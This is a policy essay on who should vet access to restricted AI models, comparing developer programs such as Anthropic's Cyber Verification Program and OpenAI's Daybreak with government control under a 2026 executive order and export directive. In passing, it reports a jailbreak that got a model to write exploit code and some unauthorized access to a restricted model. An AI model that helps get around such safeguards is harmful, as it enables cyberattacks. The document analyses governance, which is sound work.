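# Who should vet the recipients of privileged AI access: developers, governments or independent bodies

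## Privileged access, the tasks of a gatekeeper, and what capture means

The companies that build the most capable AI models reserve some models, and some versions with fewer safeguards, for people and organizations that have passed a check. Privileged access is non-public access to an AI model, a less restricted version of it, or data about it. A recipient is a person or organization that applies for or holds such access, and the gatekeeper is whoever decides which applicants get it.

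Suppose three applicants ask for the same restricted model, and someone must approve or refuse each request. A newsroom wants to test the developer's claim that the model will not help anyone plan an attack. A technical expert working for a court needs to find out why the model gave a litigant dangerous advice. A security firm wants to search its own software for flaws. Today the security firm has by far the best chance, because developers built most existing programs for security professionals and scientists. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for example, loosens the safeguards on some Claude models for approved users. It is open to security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, maintainers of open-source software, bug hunters and individual researchers, but does not list newsrooms or courts among its intended users.

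Courts, legislatures, newsrooms, research groups and civil-society organizations count here as accountability institutions when their work includes scrutinizing companies or governments. When they apply for access, the gatekeeper may be the company or government they are scrutinizing, a problem the security firm does not face. One remedy is an independent intermediary, a gatekeeper that is neither the developer nor part of a government's executive branch. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) compares three bodies that could sort AI systems into levels of access. Toh and Jain describe developers as fast but unverified and regulators as having authority but being slow and coarse, and they prefer an independent evaluation body. They have national AI safety institutes in mind, which are usually part of governments. Such an institute would be independent of the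 developer, but a newsroom investigating a ministry would also need a gatekeeper independent of the government.

### Kinds of access, and why developers restrict them

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) breaks an access decision into three parts: which aspects of a model to share, what the recipient may do with them, and which group the recipient belongs to. A gatekeeper can therefore grant an applicant one kind of access and refuse them another.

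In ordinary use, any customer can send requests and see answers, though the developer's safeguards block some of them. People who probe a model's weaknesses can abruptly lose even this access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) describes how account suspensions impede independent safety research, and asks companies to protect researchers who follow their guidelines.

Another kind of privileged access is use with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work and can help analyze compiled software without the source code. OpenAI gave it first to vetted vendors, organizations and researchers. Access is restricted to prevent misuse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability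 Evaluations* that a malicious evaluator could use a version without refusals to carry out a cyberattack. When a request doesn't reveal its purpose, the gatekeeper has to assess the person making it. Vetting would matter less if safeguards could tell a defender's request from an attacker's, but Anthropic called safeguards that are both strong and precise enough "a major challenge" when describing its plans for Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations a powerful model for defensive security work.

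Early access gives the recipient time with a model before its release. Outside evaluators get anywhere from no early access to more than 20 business days; Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Long previews take up the developer's staff time and can delay a launch, and they also give the recipient an advantage. Under a US executive order of June 2026, parts of the government may receive frontier models up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Trusted partners are organizations that the government allows to use certain models before the public can.

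The deepest kind of access reaches a model's internals or the developer's records. Internals include the activations inside the network and the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word; records include training data, internal test results and details of safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) bases its definition of an audit on "deep, secure access to non-public information" of this sort. Developers worry that such access could lead to theft or breaches of confidentiality. Outsiders can use the probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, and fuller access, without precautions, makes it easier to steal the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Charnock and colleagues think precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements, can probably contain these dangers. That may be true for professional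 evaluators, but a non-disclosure agreement suits a newspaper badly, and a court's expert may have to explain the findings in public.

Accountability institutions have reasons to want more than ordinary use of a model. When the public product refuses a request, a tester learns that a safeguard worked that time, but not what the model could do without it. Limits on the number of requests can also leave the tester with too few results for reliable statistics. The court's expert needs the version that was in service when the dispute arose, and probably the logs. A legislature might want to see a model before it affects voters. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a few senior people in a company or government could gain exclusive use of superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion and cyber offence. It recommends that frontier systems be shared with multiple stakeholders and that governments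 build technical capacity in the legislature as well as the executive. This argument depends on a forecast about future systems, but it supports letting accountability institutions use a model in their work as well as inspect it.

### Six tasks that different bodies can hold

"Vetting" covers several jobs. Anthropic's program, in its form of late 2026, shows them in one place:

1. Writing the criteria. Anthropic defines three tiers and the evidence for each. A small firm of penetration testers (specialists who break into systems with the owner's permission) that lacks a recognized accreditation must show, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers.
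2. Checking identity. Individuals present a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations supply a legal name, address and registration number.
3. Judging purpose. Applicants describe their security work and how they will use Claude.
4. Deciding. Anthropic aims to answer within two days for the lowest tier and two weeks for the middle one. It reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government.
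5. Monitoring and revoking. The company generally requires users to let it retain their data, and may withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.
6. Hearing appeals. A rejected applicant may reapply after seven days, to Anthropic.

The same body need not do all of these tasks. Anthropic already relies on outsiders for part of the work, since a testing firm can qualify by showing accreditation from the industry body CREST or full membership in an international forum of incident-response teams.

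Identity is the easiest task to standardize. OpenAI says that it wants to "avoid arbitrarily deciding who gets access", and proposes objective criteria, identity checks like those banks perform, and increasing automation. But checking a reporter's passport reveals little about what the reporter will do with the model. To explain that, the reporter has to describe an investigation, possibly to its subject. Monitoring creates the same problem after approval, since logs that would expose an attacker also expose a newsroom's lines of inquiry. OpenAI warns that its more permissive models may come with limits on "zero data retention", under which the company keeps no record of requests. A developer could check passports without much harm to the press, but newsrooms have more reason to want someone else to judge purpose and read logs.

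### What capture means

Scholars of regulation have long worried that gatekeepers may end up serving the wrong interests. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, George Stigler (1971) argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He reasoned that an industry with influence usually prefers rules that keep newcomers out to a cash subsidy, which its firms would have to share with every newcomer. Each member of the public loses only a little and so has little reason to find out. Stigler hypothesized that every industry or occupation with enough political power will seek to control entry. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The article has become the standard reference for regulatory capture, though, as Carrigan and Coglianese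 note, it never uses that phrase.

Benefit to an industry is weak evidence of capture, however. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complained that scholars and commentators diagnosed capture far too readily, and proposed a stricter definition. Regulation is captured, on their account, when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

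- set out an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the special one;
- show that the special interest acted, with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Motive alone does not prove capture. In a letter of 1892, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come to see things the railroads' way as it aged. The letter shows that one interested observer predicted capture, not that it happened, though writers have quoted it as proof ever since.

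The standard is hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss thought that the Civil Aeronautics Board came closest of any American case, but even there they found industry intent hard to prove. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in the New Rambler Review, called the definition "exceptionally demanding" because people disagree about what the public interest is. For AI access, capture can be defined more narrowly to mean that a gatekeeper's decisions come to serve the developer, the government or the gatekeeper's own members instead of its stated purpose. Published criteria make that purpose easier to identify than the public interest. Claims of capture still need careful evidence, because a panel that turns down a company's critic may have had a good reason.

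Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than without it. They call it strong when the public would do better with no regulation or a complete replacement. A panel could be weakly captured and still worth keeping if it quietly avoids a developer's harshest critics but admits competent testers who publish what they find. A panel is closer to what Olney had in mind if it admits only the developer's friends and its approval persuades the public that scrutiny is under way.

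A developer may want to admit customers and exclude critics, but other parties can also capture a gatekeeper. A government may favor its allies or exclude foreigners, and it can pressure developers as well as vetting panels. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that without a shared standard for access, each AI company negotiates with Washington alone and can do little to resist. A profession can capture its own gatekeeper. Stigler treated occupational licensing as a barrier to entry, although the statistical support was thin, with over half of the estimated effects statistically insignificant. A press body that recognizes staff reporters but turns away freelancers would fit this pattern.

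Influence can reach a gatekeeper through five channels. Appointment is the most direct, because whoever picks and rewards the members can choose people who already agree with them. Stigler argued that preaching to commissioners was useless, and that reformers had to change the commission's political support and stop rewarding commissioners for serving the industry. Funding works more slowly. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats it as a structural risk when evaluators depend on revenue from the companies they evaluate. It compares them to the big audit firms and to credit-rating agencies before 2008, when the issuers of securities paid for their own ratings.

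Dependence on developers for information is harder to prevent. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation and industry's superior knowledge make capture more likely, and names AI tools as a prime example. A panel that must judge whether a newsroom's request is dangerous will probably have to ask the developer how dangerous the model is. Over time, its members may also adopt the developer's assumptions without noticing. Carpenter and Moss would count this as capture only if the developer had intended it.

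Control over supply matters more for AI than for most licensed activities. A licensed barber can open a shop, but an approved recipient can't use a model until the developer provides access. The developer can refuse, delay, or deliver a version too limited to be useful. Only a duty to supply, a legal or contractual obligation to give access to anyone the gatekeeper approves, removes that choice, and even then a government can block access. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals. According to RUSI, the company cut off every customer to comply.

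Threats of retaliation can sway a gatekeeper without money or allies on the panel. Carpenter and Moss cite models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but backs down for fear of political or legal reprisal. Governments can frighten companies in the same way. The US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the company over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

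### Wrongful refusal and wrongful approval

Even an honest gatekeeper will make mistakes. Wrongful refusal means turning down a legitimate applicant, for instance because it is a critic. Wrongful approval means admitting an impostor or someone who will misuse the access. Kembery and colleagues write that loose access can spread dangerous capabilities, while tight access can delay safety research and concentrate power over the technology.

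Reducing one error tends to raise the other because the gatekeeper has to infer intentions from evidence. If it scores each applicant's evidence and approves everyone who reaches a threshold, honest and dishonest applicants' scores will overlap, because some honest applicants have thin records and some dishonest ones have good forgeries. Raising the threshold therefore shuts out more honest newcomers as well as more impostors. Anthropic's requirement of a year-old business registration would stop a shell company set up last month, but also a firm that experienced testers founded last month. Better evidence can reduce both errors at once, which is a serious argument for involving people who know the applicants' work, such as reporters' editors.

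The kind of access affects how much error a gatekeeper can tolerate. A developer that hosts a model can watch its use and cut off an impostor. Toh and Jain stress that once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can do neither with that copy.

Wrongful approvals are also easier to notice than wrongful refusals, because an approval may lead to an attack that people trace back to the gatekeeper, while a refusal may only prevent an article from being written. Gatekeepers therefore have a reason to lean toward refusal even when nobody has captured them, and a captured gatekeeper can present the exclusion of a critic as caution. Distinguishing caution from capture requires comparing the critic's case with those of applicants who had similar credentials but asked less awkward questions, which is possible only if someone outside can see the decisions.

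The same questions apply to a company's verification desk, a ministry, a regulator and a bar association:

- Who writes the rules?
- Who decides on each applicant?
- Who pays for the work?
- Who can overrule the decision?
- Who must deliver the access once the gatekeeper has said yes?

The theoretical answers need checking against what happened when a company or government wanted to deny or grant someone access.

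## Selection by the developer: Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs for security professionals

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into software that the company decided not to release it to the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave roughly 50 organizations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic argued that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly "beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely".

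Anthropic chose the recipients, set the terms and paid for much of the use. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports 11 founding partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and 40 further organizations. Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits across the project and donated $4 million to support open-source security.

It was less clear how Anthropic had picked them. The trade site Tech Jacks Solutions complained in April that the company had published no criteria for membership. With no stated standard to meet, organizations lobbied. By June they had spent two months pressing Anthropic for access behind the scenes, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Lobbying favors applicants who already know someone at the company, and a regional newspaper or a county court probably doesn't.

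On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, and this time it explained its choices. It said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners worked in fields such as power, water, healthcare and communications, and many maintained software that other organizations depend on. Potential harm is a sensible basis for deciding whose software to repair first, but very few newsrooms, courts or human-rights groups could qualify on that basis, because their importance has little to do with how many people run their code.

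Anthropic did not publish a list of the newcomers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* cites sources who named two of them, the security firms Netskope and Rubrik. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

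Anthropic expanded the program after working for several weeks with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. It did not say whether existing partners influenced who joined. If they did, a security vendor in the first group could have influenced whether its competitors got the same tool, the kind of entry barrier that Stigler expected industries to seek.

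The original terms would also have been hard for a newsroom or a court's expert to accept. Partners signed non-disclosure agreements that stopped them from sharing the vulnerabilities they found with anyone outside the group, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. In May Anthropic let them share those findings with outside security teams, open-source maintainers and the public. Secrecy about unrepaired flaws is ordinary practice in security, but under both sets of terms the developer decided what recipients could say about their findings.

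### The Cyber Verification Program

While Glasswing was running, an older program gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6 the company merged the two programs. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Anthropic vets users because the safeguards on its generally available models block most security work, including defenders' work. Anyone whose legitimate work is blocked can now apply for one of three tiers.

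| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorized penetration testing, imitating attackers, writing code that exploits flaws | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |
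| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also proof of an established testing team or firm | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Security conditions | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced at least every seven days | Also phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, network controls, background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
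| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

Starting December 15, 2026, Defense Access requires phishing-resistant login and no longer accepts long-lived access keys. Every tier covers Mythos 5.2 and recent Opus and Sonnet models. The tiers change only the cyber safeguards, so biology safeguards stay in place for these users. Anthropic vets life scientists separately under its Life Sciences Verification Program.

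The data-retention rule does not apply to organizations that already hold an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic also plans a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organizations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. If newsrooms are eligible, that would ease their worry about their logs, though Anthropic would presumably still need a way to check the logs for misuse.

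Applicants for the middle tier rely mainly on credentials that the security industry recognizes. A testing firm can cite a recent credit for reporting a publicly catalogued flaw. An in-house team names its leader, confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test, and supplies professional certificates, published research or a redacted test report. A company's team, unlike a government team, must also document its wider security program, for instance with an audit certificate. These rules make decisions fairly predictable for security firms, but even a famous investigative newsroom would have nothing suitable to submit if it had no testing team.

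Anthropic moves Glasswing members straight into the highest tier and requires no new approval for current models. These members include the roughly 50 organizations it chose before publishing any criteria. Newcomers must wait for the joint review with the US government, which has no target date. The early members had passed some kind of vetting, and repeating it might have interrupted useful work, but they still have the advantage they gained in April through an informal process that has since ended.

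The published rules have also changed quickly. In October Anthropic listed general reasons for which an organization might not get access:

- its main business is something other than defense;
- Anthropic cannot confirm who it is or what it does;
- someone could divert the capabilities, or compel the organization to hand over access;
- it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers.

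By December Anthropic had dropped this list from its help page, which now has fuller instructions about evidence. Applicants can more easily see what to submit, but have less idea of what might count against them. The risk of compelled access is real, and it is greatest for groups in countries where the police can seize a computer and demand the password. Those groups may also badly need help with security.

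### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI opened its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, to individuals much earlier. The program began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added more tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. TestingCatalog reported that OpenAI aimed to admit thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams through the April expansion. OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak, and in August it introduced two levels, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorized attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

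An individual can apply only for Blue. The applicant must be at least 18 and have a paid plan, and then goes through these steps:

1. Turn on a stricter form of account security, which disables password login.
2. Register at least one physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in.
3. Verify their identity.
4. Wait for a decision, which OpenAI does not guarantee will be favorable even if everything else is in order.

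Organizations apply through a separate form, where they describe their security capabilities, the work they want to do and the account they will use. Red requires its own approval and stronger verification. All Red organizations can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialized model. OpenAI launched a stronger one, GPT-6-Cyber, on November 5, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*. Even Red members need further approval to use it.

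When OpenAI reviews applications, it considers identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The first three are usual screening criteria. The fourth is about the applicant's value to the field rather than its honesty, and OpenAI could use it to refuse almost anyone without accusing them of anything. OpenAI also says that some individuals may have Red access, although individuals cannot apply for it, and it does not explain these exceptions.

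Approved individuals have been falling behind organizations in access as the models improve. In September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached "Critical", a level at which a model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives this as the reason for stronger safeguards. Blue members still get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but on Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol they face the same safeguards as the public. OpenAI says it is working to loosen Astra's safeguards for them. For now, an independent researcher in Anthropic's lowest tier can use its strongest public family of models with adjusted safeguards, while an equally well-verified researcher in OpenAI's program can't do the same with OpenAI's.

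### Routes for newsrooms, courts, legislatures and NGOs

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names newsrooms, courts or legislatures among its intended recipients, but neither excludes them. Anthropic accepts applications from companies, nonprofits, universities, government teams and "other" organizations, so an NGO or a newspaper's security staff has a clear way to apply. The security team of a parliament or court might apply as a government team, although Anthropic does not say whether the term extends beyond the executive. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* asks organizations whether they are government entities or work for one.

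These programs are for defending systems. By default, Anthropic's members may work on their own code, products and infrastructure, and may look independently for flaws to report to whoever can fix them. OpenAI's members may work on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. A newspaper could use either program to look for intruders on its servers. But Anthropic's program has no category for a reporter who wants to find out whether Claude would help someone plan an attack. A court's expert could not use these programs to get the logs of a litigant's conversations, and a legislature could not use them to study a model before voting on a law.

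An NGO that checks journalists' phones for spyware is perhaps the accountability institution most likely to benefit, but its case is harder because the phones belong to other people. Defense Access covers malware analysis. If the journalists count as customers, however, the NGO would need separate approval to provide a managed service, in which its own staff operate the model and customers see only the finished results. OpenAI would require the phone owner's permission, and it forbids members to extend access to outside users.

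Cost is less of an obstacle than it was, at least for defensive work. Anthropic's program requires a paid plan, but in September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for the defenders of essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). Nonprofits can apply for part of the subsidy, though applying does not guarantee eligibility (*Apply for Daybreak access credits*). A week later, OpenAI offered US federal, state, local and tribal governments free licenses, half-price usage and more support for their security staff (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*). OpenAI both funds these subsidies and decides who gets access.

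Rejected applicants have few remedies. Anthropic promises to email a decision or a request for more information, but it does not promise to give reasons, and it offers no appeal beyond the chance to reapply. It advises rejected applicants to reapply with stronger evidence, which is hard to do without knowing what was weak about the first application.

OpenAI says more explicitly that if verification fails and the account remains ineligible, its support staff cannot override the decision or give details about the checks behind it. People who lose access because of their plan or security settings do get a notice that identifies the problem. An impostor who learns why one forgery failed can make a better one, which would justify withholding some details from some applicants. But that risk doesn't explain why nobody outside the team that made a decision can review it.

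OpenAI corrected a technical problem in its verification process and removed access from the affected Blue members. It apologized and accepted responsibility for the error, but told them to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee that they would be readmitted.

### What the Mozilla study found in 2024

Concern about developers as gatekeepers predates these programs. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, examined how OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection treated outside researchers. Harrington and Vermeulen read the companies' policies and interviewed researchers, mostly in March and April 2024. They concluded that control over access let developers favor research that matched their internal priorities or posed less of a commercial threat.

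The evidence that developers had this power is stronger than the evidence that they used it against critics. Applicants often had to disclose their research plans to the company they wanted to study. OpenAI acknowledged that the outsiders who tested GPT-4 before its release were skewed toward English-speaking academics in the United States, Canada and Britain, and later recruited more widely. Cohere and OpenAI listed the research topics that most interested them, which may have influenced what researchers proposed. Earlier work that the study drew on found a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get access. That impression is weak evidence, but the lobbying over Mythos two years later makes it easier to believe.

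The most troubling case involved Midjourney. Researchers were testing whether its image generator produced images that might infringe copyright, which had obvious legal consequences for the company. Midjourney closed several of their paid accounts without a refund. The researchers may well have broken its terms of use, since such tests often try to produce forbidden output. This makes the case hard to judge, because closing the accounts could both enforce a general rule and remove unwelcome investigators, and outsiders cannot tell which Midjourney intended.

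In 2024 Harrington and Vermeulen found the selection processes for subsidized research access somewhat unclear, with reviews taking about four weeks at Anthropic and four to six at OpenAI. Anthropic now publishes evidence requirements for its security tiers and has set shorter review targets for the two lower ones. In *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026), it also announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions and extended its research credits beyond the biological sciences, which had received most of them.

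But the larger programs serve people who want to use the models, while the 2024 study was mainly about people who wanted to examine them. Scientists can use free credits to work on proteins or number theory, and security teams can repair software, without anyone learning more about how the developer tests its safeguards. Anthropic named safety testers among its priorities for later Glasswing expansions. Its control over selection has hardly changed, and in the rules for its science credits it calls its judging decisions "final and binding". Harrington and Vermeulen recommended that policymakers create a program with an independent mediator, but neither company's security program has one.

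### The case for developers, and their conflict of interest

Developers can act quickly. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners when it announced the model, and had admitted about 200 organizations within two months. A new public body would probably still have been hiring staff at that point. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. That figure comes from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners, and the company thinks it is an undercount. The result suggests that Anthropic chose organizations that could use the model well. It is unknown whether others would have done as well or better, because they didn't have access.

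Developers also know their models. When OpenAI concluded that Astra could attack well-protected systems with little human help, it could adjust each tier's safeguards. An outside gatekeeper would have depended on OpenAI's test results, and would do so again for each new model. This knowledge is most useful for judging how dangerous a capability is, and helps little in checking whether a particular newsroom or NGO is genuine, since developers have no special expertise in that.

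The developer's best argument for choosing the recipients itself is probably that it can monitor a model it hosts. But Just Security reported that at least one group gained unauthorized access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

A developer may also be held responsible, in court or at least in public, for harm that an approved user causes. It seems fair that whoever bears the blame should have a say in who gets access, and a gatekeeper that faces no consequences might be careless. But developers are blamed mostly for wrongful approvals, so liability strengthens the tendency to refuse that any gatekeeper already has.

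Developers also have commercial reasons for choosing some applicants over others. Axios pointed out that selective access lets them earn money from hacking tools while keeping those tools away from criminals, and both Anthropic and OpenAI are considering selling shares to the public. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all founding partners of Glasswing, also offer Claude to customers through their cloud services. But they maintain software that much of the world runs on, so almost any gatekeeper would have put them near the top of the list. Nobody can tell from the membership list alone whether Anthropic was rewarding business partners or protecting important code. OpenAI states that a contract or purchase does not guarantee access. This rule is useful, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI follows it.

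There is little evidence from 2026 on whether the companies exclude critics. The reports in Axios, CyberScoop and Just Security describe lobbying and secrecy, but no critic whom either company turned away. CyberScoop reported that Mozilla, whose foundation had supported the unflattering study of 2024, tested Mythos Preview and used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. This is some evidence against exclusion, but Mozilla's widely used browser makes it a very attractive partner, and it was repairing its own product rather than investigating Anthropic's. A small group that had criticized the company and had no important software to protect would be a better test, but neither company's program pages give the figures on applications and refusals that such a test requires.

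European allies of the United States also complained, asking why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security, according to Just Security. The US administration had more influence. Besides sharing in the review for Anthropic's highest tier, it reportedly opposed a plan to add 70 organizations to Glasswing.

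## Selection by the government: the White House list of trusted partners

In late April 2026, members of the Trump administration told Anthropic they opposed its plan to give about 70 more companies and organizations access to Mythos Preview. *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* (Lowenkron and Anderson) attributes this to an anonymous official. According to the Wall Street Journal, officials feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without affecting the government's use of the model. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

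A small group from a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. This was a better reason for caution than the officials' reported objection, which was mainly that of a customer protecting its service. Bloomberg's report mentions no legal basis for the objection. Anthropic kept talking to the government and admitted some 150 organizations about a month later. The objection didn't stop the expansion, though it may have delayed it or changed which organizations were admitted.

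### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, the day Anthropic announced that expansion. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other security work. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

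1. ask whether a model under development is covered;
2. give the government a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
3. work with the government to select those partners.

The law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out that the 30 days run before the release to partners, not the public release. Officials can therefore study a model before they help choose who sees it next. Under the order, the partners' purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A bank or a power company fits that description much better than a newsroom. The order also asks agencies to help state and local authorities get defensive tools, so a county court might qualify as an office that needs protection, but not as one that wants to examine the model.

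Trump based the framework on the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws, and named no specific statute. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute, and that courts would have blocked an attempt. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so an organization left off the list cannot sue under it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear how agencies will fund some of the new work.

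Critics of the draft order had feared that the voluntary review would become compulsory. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the draft gave the government 90 days with each model, and the final version cut this to 30 but kept the disclaimer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the order "gets the balance right". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) still warned that companies could come to feel obliged to accept the review period and the tier of trusted partners.

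### The directive of June 12 and its reversal

Ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger power. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and given Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

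Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that got the model to identify software flaws and in one case to write code exploiting a flaw. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Reuters obtained the letter and reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had cited possible use of the models by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia, according to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026). Both accounts may be right, because Lutnick could have named a threat without explaining how the jailbreak made it worse.

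Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing center had examined its safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The administration said that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's warning.

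The directive was compulsory, but the government published neither its text nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the authority was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets Commerce inform a company privately that it needs a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. It had apparently never used one to cut off all foreigners, including those living in the United States.

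On June 26 Commerce reopened Mythos 5 to approved organizations when Lutnick, in a letter to Anthropic, dropped the license requirement for those named in an annex and for their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts their number at more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The controls stayed in place for everyone else, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For those few days, a cabinet secretary decided who could use the model and could enforce his refusals under export law.

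Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. According to the announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, neither model required a license any longer. Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff for joint research, and computing power for testing. DW reports that Lutnick linked lifting the restrictions to commitments by the company.

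Anthropic no longer needed a license to restore access to Mythos 5 for the remaining Glasswing partners, American and foreign, but it said that it was still coordinating with the government on doing so.

### What "voluntary" meant in practice

Unlike Anthropic, which had received an order, OpenAI received a request. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science and technology policy office asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Quartz (2026). On June 26, OpenAI released the model to about 20 partners. It said publicly that it had told the government which partners were taking part. In a memo to employees, Altman wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

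Telling officials who a company's customers are is very different from needing their permission. The memo is probably more accurate, since Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also reports that the government approved each customer and that OpenAI had not anticipated this. Fortune reported that OpenAI nevertheless called its own situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI also said that such a process should not become the long-term default. In early July the government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

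OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but two weeks earlier its main competitor had lost two products in one evening. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the directive an implicit threat to every developer. That this threat influenced OpenAI is an inference, and the company had other reasons to cooperate. RUSI points out that contracts with the national security agencies are lucrative enough for companies to offer access even without a threat.

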